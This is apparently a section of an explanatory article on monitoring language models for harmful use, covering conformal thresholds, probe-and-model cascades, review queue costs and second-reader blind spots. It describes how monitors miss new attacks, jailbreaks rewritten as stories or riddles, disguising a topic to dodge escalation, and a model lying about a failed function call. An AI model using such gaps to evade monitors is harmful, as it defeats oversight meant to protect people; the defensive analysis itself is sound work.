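A conformal threshold is a cutoff that a developer chooses by ranking scores, which guarantees a limit on the false-positive rate if new harmless conversations come from the same distribution as the ranked ones. Suppose the developer has harm scores for 999 harmless conversations and wants a false-positive rate of at most 1%. The threshold is the 990th-lowest score. The next harmless conversation's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top ten places, which has a 1% chance.

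This argument holds even if the monitor is badly calibrated or useless. The same method can limit misses if the developer ranks harmful examples instead. Applying it to an OOD score limits how many familiar inputs go to review, but doesn't guarantee anything about how many unfamiliar ones do.

The guarantee also holds only on average. A monitor could meet the 1% target by flagging half the conversations in a rare category that makes up 2% of traffic and none outside it.

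A shift breaks the guarantee because the new conversation is no longer interchangeable with the 999 old ones. If harmless Swahili chats tend to score higher than English ones, a harmless Swahili chat has much more than a 1% chance of landing in the top ten. Statisticians can repair the guarantee for some shifts by giving more weight to the kinds of calibration examples that are more common in the new traffic. But the correct weights are density ratios, which are again unknown. No weighting helps with a kind of input that never occurs in the calibration data.

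A developer can also set one conformal threshold for each label and have the monitor abstain when both labels fit or neither does. With a single harm score, those cases all fall between the two thresholds. An input scored 0.018 will normally fall below both, so the monitor will label it "safe", as it would an ordinary chat.

### What triggers a second look

Developers have built several systems in which a cheap monitor reads everything and passes some cases on. These are called cascades.

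Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the score of their Gemini probe. The probe labels a prompt "safe" if its score is below the lower threshold and "harmful" if it is above the upper one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash decides the cases in between. When about 8% of prompts went to Flash, this cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. A version that cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt also beat Flash. The cascade can beat Flash because the probe is better on some prompts, and the error rose when more prompts went to Flash than at the best setting. However, this evidence is limited because most of the error bars overlap and the researchers identified the best setting from results on the test data.

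To find good thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start with a system that sends every prompt to Flash. They then return prompts to the probe from both ends of the score range, always taking the step that adds the least error for each Flash call avoided. The two ends don't affect each other, so this is fast even for large datasets.

McKenzie and colleagues sent the texts whose probe scores were closest to the median to a larger model, then averaged the two scores. They used the median rather than 0.5 because their probes were imperfectly calibrated. The combination usually did better than either the probe or the larger model alone. When the larger model was a fine-tuned Llama with 8 billion parameters, sending it 40% of the texts and leaving the rest to the probe worked as well as having it read all of them. Adding a weak second model, a small prompted Gemma, made the results much worse than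 the probe's alone.

The median worked partly because half of the test texts were high-stakes, which put it near the boundary between the classes. If only 1% of real traffic were high-stakes, the median text would be an ordinary low-stakes one, and the larger model would review the cases that least need it. McKenzie and colleagues say they wouldn't recommend this selection method for deployment.

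Anthropic's system escalates exchanges that look suspicious, rather than those it is unsure about. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that scores every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When the score exceeds a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange too. The final logit is 0.55 times the probe's plus 0.45 times the classifier's. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Fewer than one in 100 escalated exchanges would therefore have led to a refusal, so the probe's threshold can be low without causing many refusals.

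| System | Trigger for the second look | Share sent on | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kramár and colleagues | Middling probe score | About 8% | Larger model's verdict |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Probe score near the median | 10% to 100%, in steps | Average of both scores |
| Cunningham and colleagues | High probe score | About 5.5% | Weighted sum of both logits |

None of these systems uses unfamiliarity as a reason to send an input on. If the probe confidently scores a new kind of attack as safe, the input never reaches the second reader. Sending on only inputs with scores in a middle band would also leave in place most of the confident false alarms that Shire and Kim found.

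Cunningham and colleagues mention a different trigger in OpenAI's system, where a fast first classifier only checks whether the content relates to biology. Even a new kind of attack that seemed harmless would get a second look if the classifier recognised its topic, so an attacker would have to disguise the topic to avoid one.

A more ambitious approach, learning to defer, trains a router to predict from features of the input whether the monitor or the larger model is likely to do better. For example, if the larger model does no better than chance on some type of prompt, the router can learn not to send it those prompts. Kramár and colleagues note that such methods might beat their two thresholds but make training more complicated. The router also learns from examples, so it has the same problem as the monitor with features that never occurred in training.

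### Reviewing a million conversations

Suppose a developer also uses an OOD score to trigger review. The monitor receives a million conversations, of which 5,000 are harmless but new, such as chats in Swahili. The OOD threshold sends 1% of familiar conversations to review. It could send 98.4% of the new ones, the rate for Feng and colleagues' Mahalanobis monitor, or 7.6%, the rate after they added 20 Swahili chats to the detector's data.

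| Conversations sent to review | At 98.4% | At 7.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar (1% of 995,000) | 9,950 | 9,950 |
| New and harmless (of 5,000) | 4,920 | 380 |
| **Total** | **14,870** | **10,330** |

In the first case, the new conversations are 0.5% of the traffic but a third of the queue. At two minutes each, the reviews would take about 496 hours, compared with 344 in the second case. Familiar conversations make up most of the queue in both cases, and a better detector of unfamiliar inputs wouldn't reduce their number unless the developer also raised the threshold.

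Suppose the traffic also includes 50 attacks of a new kind, and the detector catches 8.5% of them, the rate at which the Mahalanobis monitor caught hidden tool calls. Reviewers would find about four attacks among the nearly 14,900 conversations they read, or one in roughly 3,500. With the costs used earlier, reviewing is worthwhile only if at least one in 50 of the reviewed conversations is harmful. The reviews would cost about 14,900 and prevent losses of about 200.

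If the rate were 64.7%, as it is for jailbreaks, reviewers would find about 32 attacks. Missing an attack would then have to be about 460 times as bad as doing a review to justify the queue. That may be true of help with a biological weapon, but probably not of most spam.

### After the monitor abstains

A much bigger queue is affordable if a larger model reads it first and passes the few conversations it flags to a person. If the model can read a conversation for a hundredth of the price of a human review, reading the 14,900 conversations in this queue costs as much as about 149 human reviews. That is less than the 200 saved by catching four attacks, assuming the model recognises all four. Anthropic's probe would send its second classifier about 55,000 conversations per million, nearly four times as many as this queue.

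Human reviewers can investigate context that no model has, but they are slow. The conversation must wait for them or continue without protection, and the penalty of 1 per review doesn't account for the wait. For an AI agent, the developer could delay only the risky step, such as sending an email or making a payment, while the agent continues the rest of its task.

Blocking every case on which the monitor abstains is fast and needs no reviewers. In the example, it would cost about 74,000 (14,870 × 5) because nearly all the conversations are harmless. It would also shut out almost every Swahili speaker. Blocking makes more sense for a narrow category where a miss could be catastrophic and harmless requests are rare.

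The last option is to let the conversation through and log it for retraining. This offers no protection at first, but it can improve the monitor quickly. McKenzie and colleagues found that fine-tuning a probe on as few as 32 labelled texts from its deployment setting helped, and that with more texts it outperformed their best prompted model. However, half of the added texts were high-stakes, and finding the 16 attacks needed for a similar set of 32 would take about 56,000 reviews in the queue above.

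Harmless examples are much easier to collect. A random sample of 100 conversations from the larger queue would include about 33 in Swahili, more than the 20 that Feng and colleagues needed to cut false alarms. But training the monitor on harmless examples alone could backfire, as it did with the honest reports of failed function calls.

Unlabelled logs can also be useful. Narasimhan and colleagues trained a system to tell familiar images from a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones, then corrected its estimates to account for the familiar images in the mixture. When 10% of the mixture was outliers of the same kind as those in the test, their method gave the best results on five of seven datasets. When the outliers were of a different kind, methods that had never seen an outlier often did better. Only about 0.5% of the conversations in the million-conversation example are new, which would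 make the density ratio harder to learn.

Someone has to choose among these responses before the alerts arrive. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes an update strategy for machines such as self-driving cars. The strategy specifies the immediate action for each alert, how to assess its impact, and what to do about the underlying problem. A language-model monitor also needs such a strategy, because an abstention without a planned response usually amounts to passing or blocking the input.

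### The second reader's blind spots

The cost rule assumed that reviewers are always right. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the second reader in the Gemini cascade, missed 21% of attacks rewritten as stories and flagged 14% of short hard negatives. With these error rates, the expected cost of a review is no longer 1 but

$$1 + 0.21 \times 50h + 0.14 \times 5(1-h) = 1.7 + 9.8h$$

Passing is now better than review when *h* is below 0.04, and blocking is better when it is above 0.22. The range worth reviewing shrinks from 0.02–0.8 to 0.04–0.22. A developer who kept the old thresholds would send the reader many cases in which the reader's mistakes outweigh the benefit of review.

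It also matters whether the two readers make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses 20 of 100 attacks, both read everything, and an alarm from either one is enough. Together they miss about four attacks if their errors are independent, but all 20 if they both miss the same ones.

Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores on attempted jailbreaks agreed less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with the small classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two external classifiers. All three were trained on similar data, so the difference is probably because the probe uses Claude's hidden states while the classifiers use the text. Similar training data could still give them shared gaps. If that data contained no failed function calls, both the probe and the classifiers might miss the lie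 about the playlist.

A reader that sees only part of the conversation can also miss an attack. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a user gives the model a riddle about capturing "winter's breath", and the answer describes how to make hydrochloric acid. The metaphors in the answer look harmless to a classifier that doesn't also read the question, which contains the clues. In tests where people tried to break the safeguards, a system that read both had 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for an older system that checked questions and answers separately. The older system's rate would give about four in 226,000, so the difference could be due to chance. Still, the reasoning for reading both is sound, and it applies to human reviewers too.

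Two monitors used together can still fail. Paid testers found no single method that got an early two-stage version of Anthropic's system to answer all their target questions in nearly full detail. However, experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort.

A developer should therefore test the second reader on the cases the first monitor sends it, where its error rate may be much higher than on all traffic. If a reader is wrong on 1% of all traffic, and all of those errors fall within the 5.5% of cases that the first monitor sends on, it is wrong on 18% of the cases it receives.
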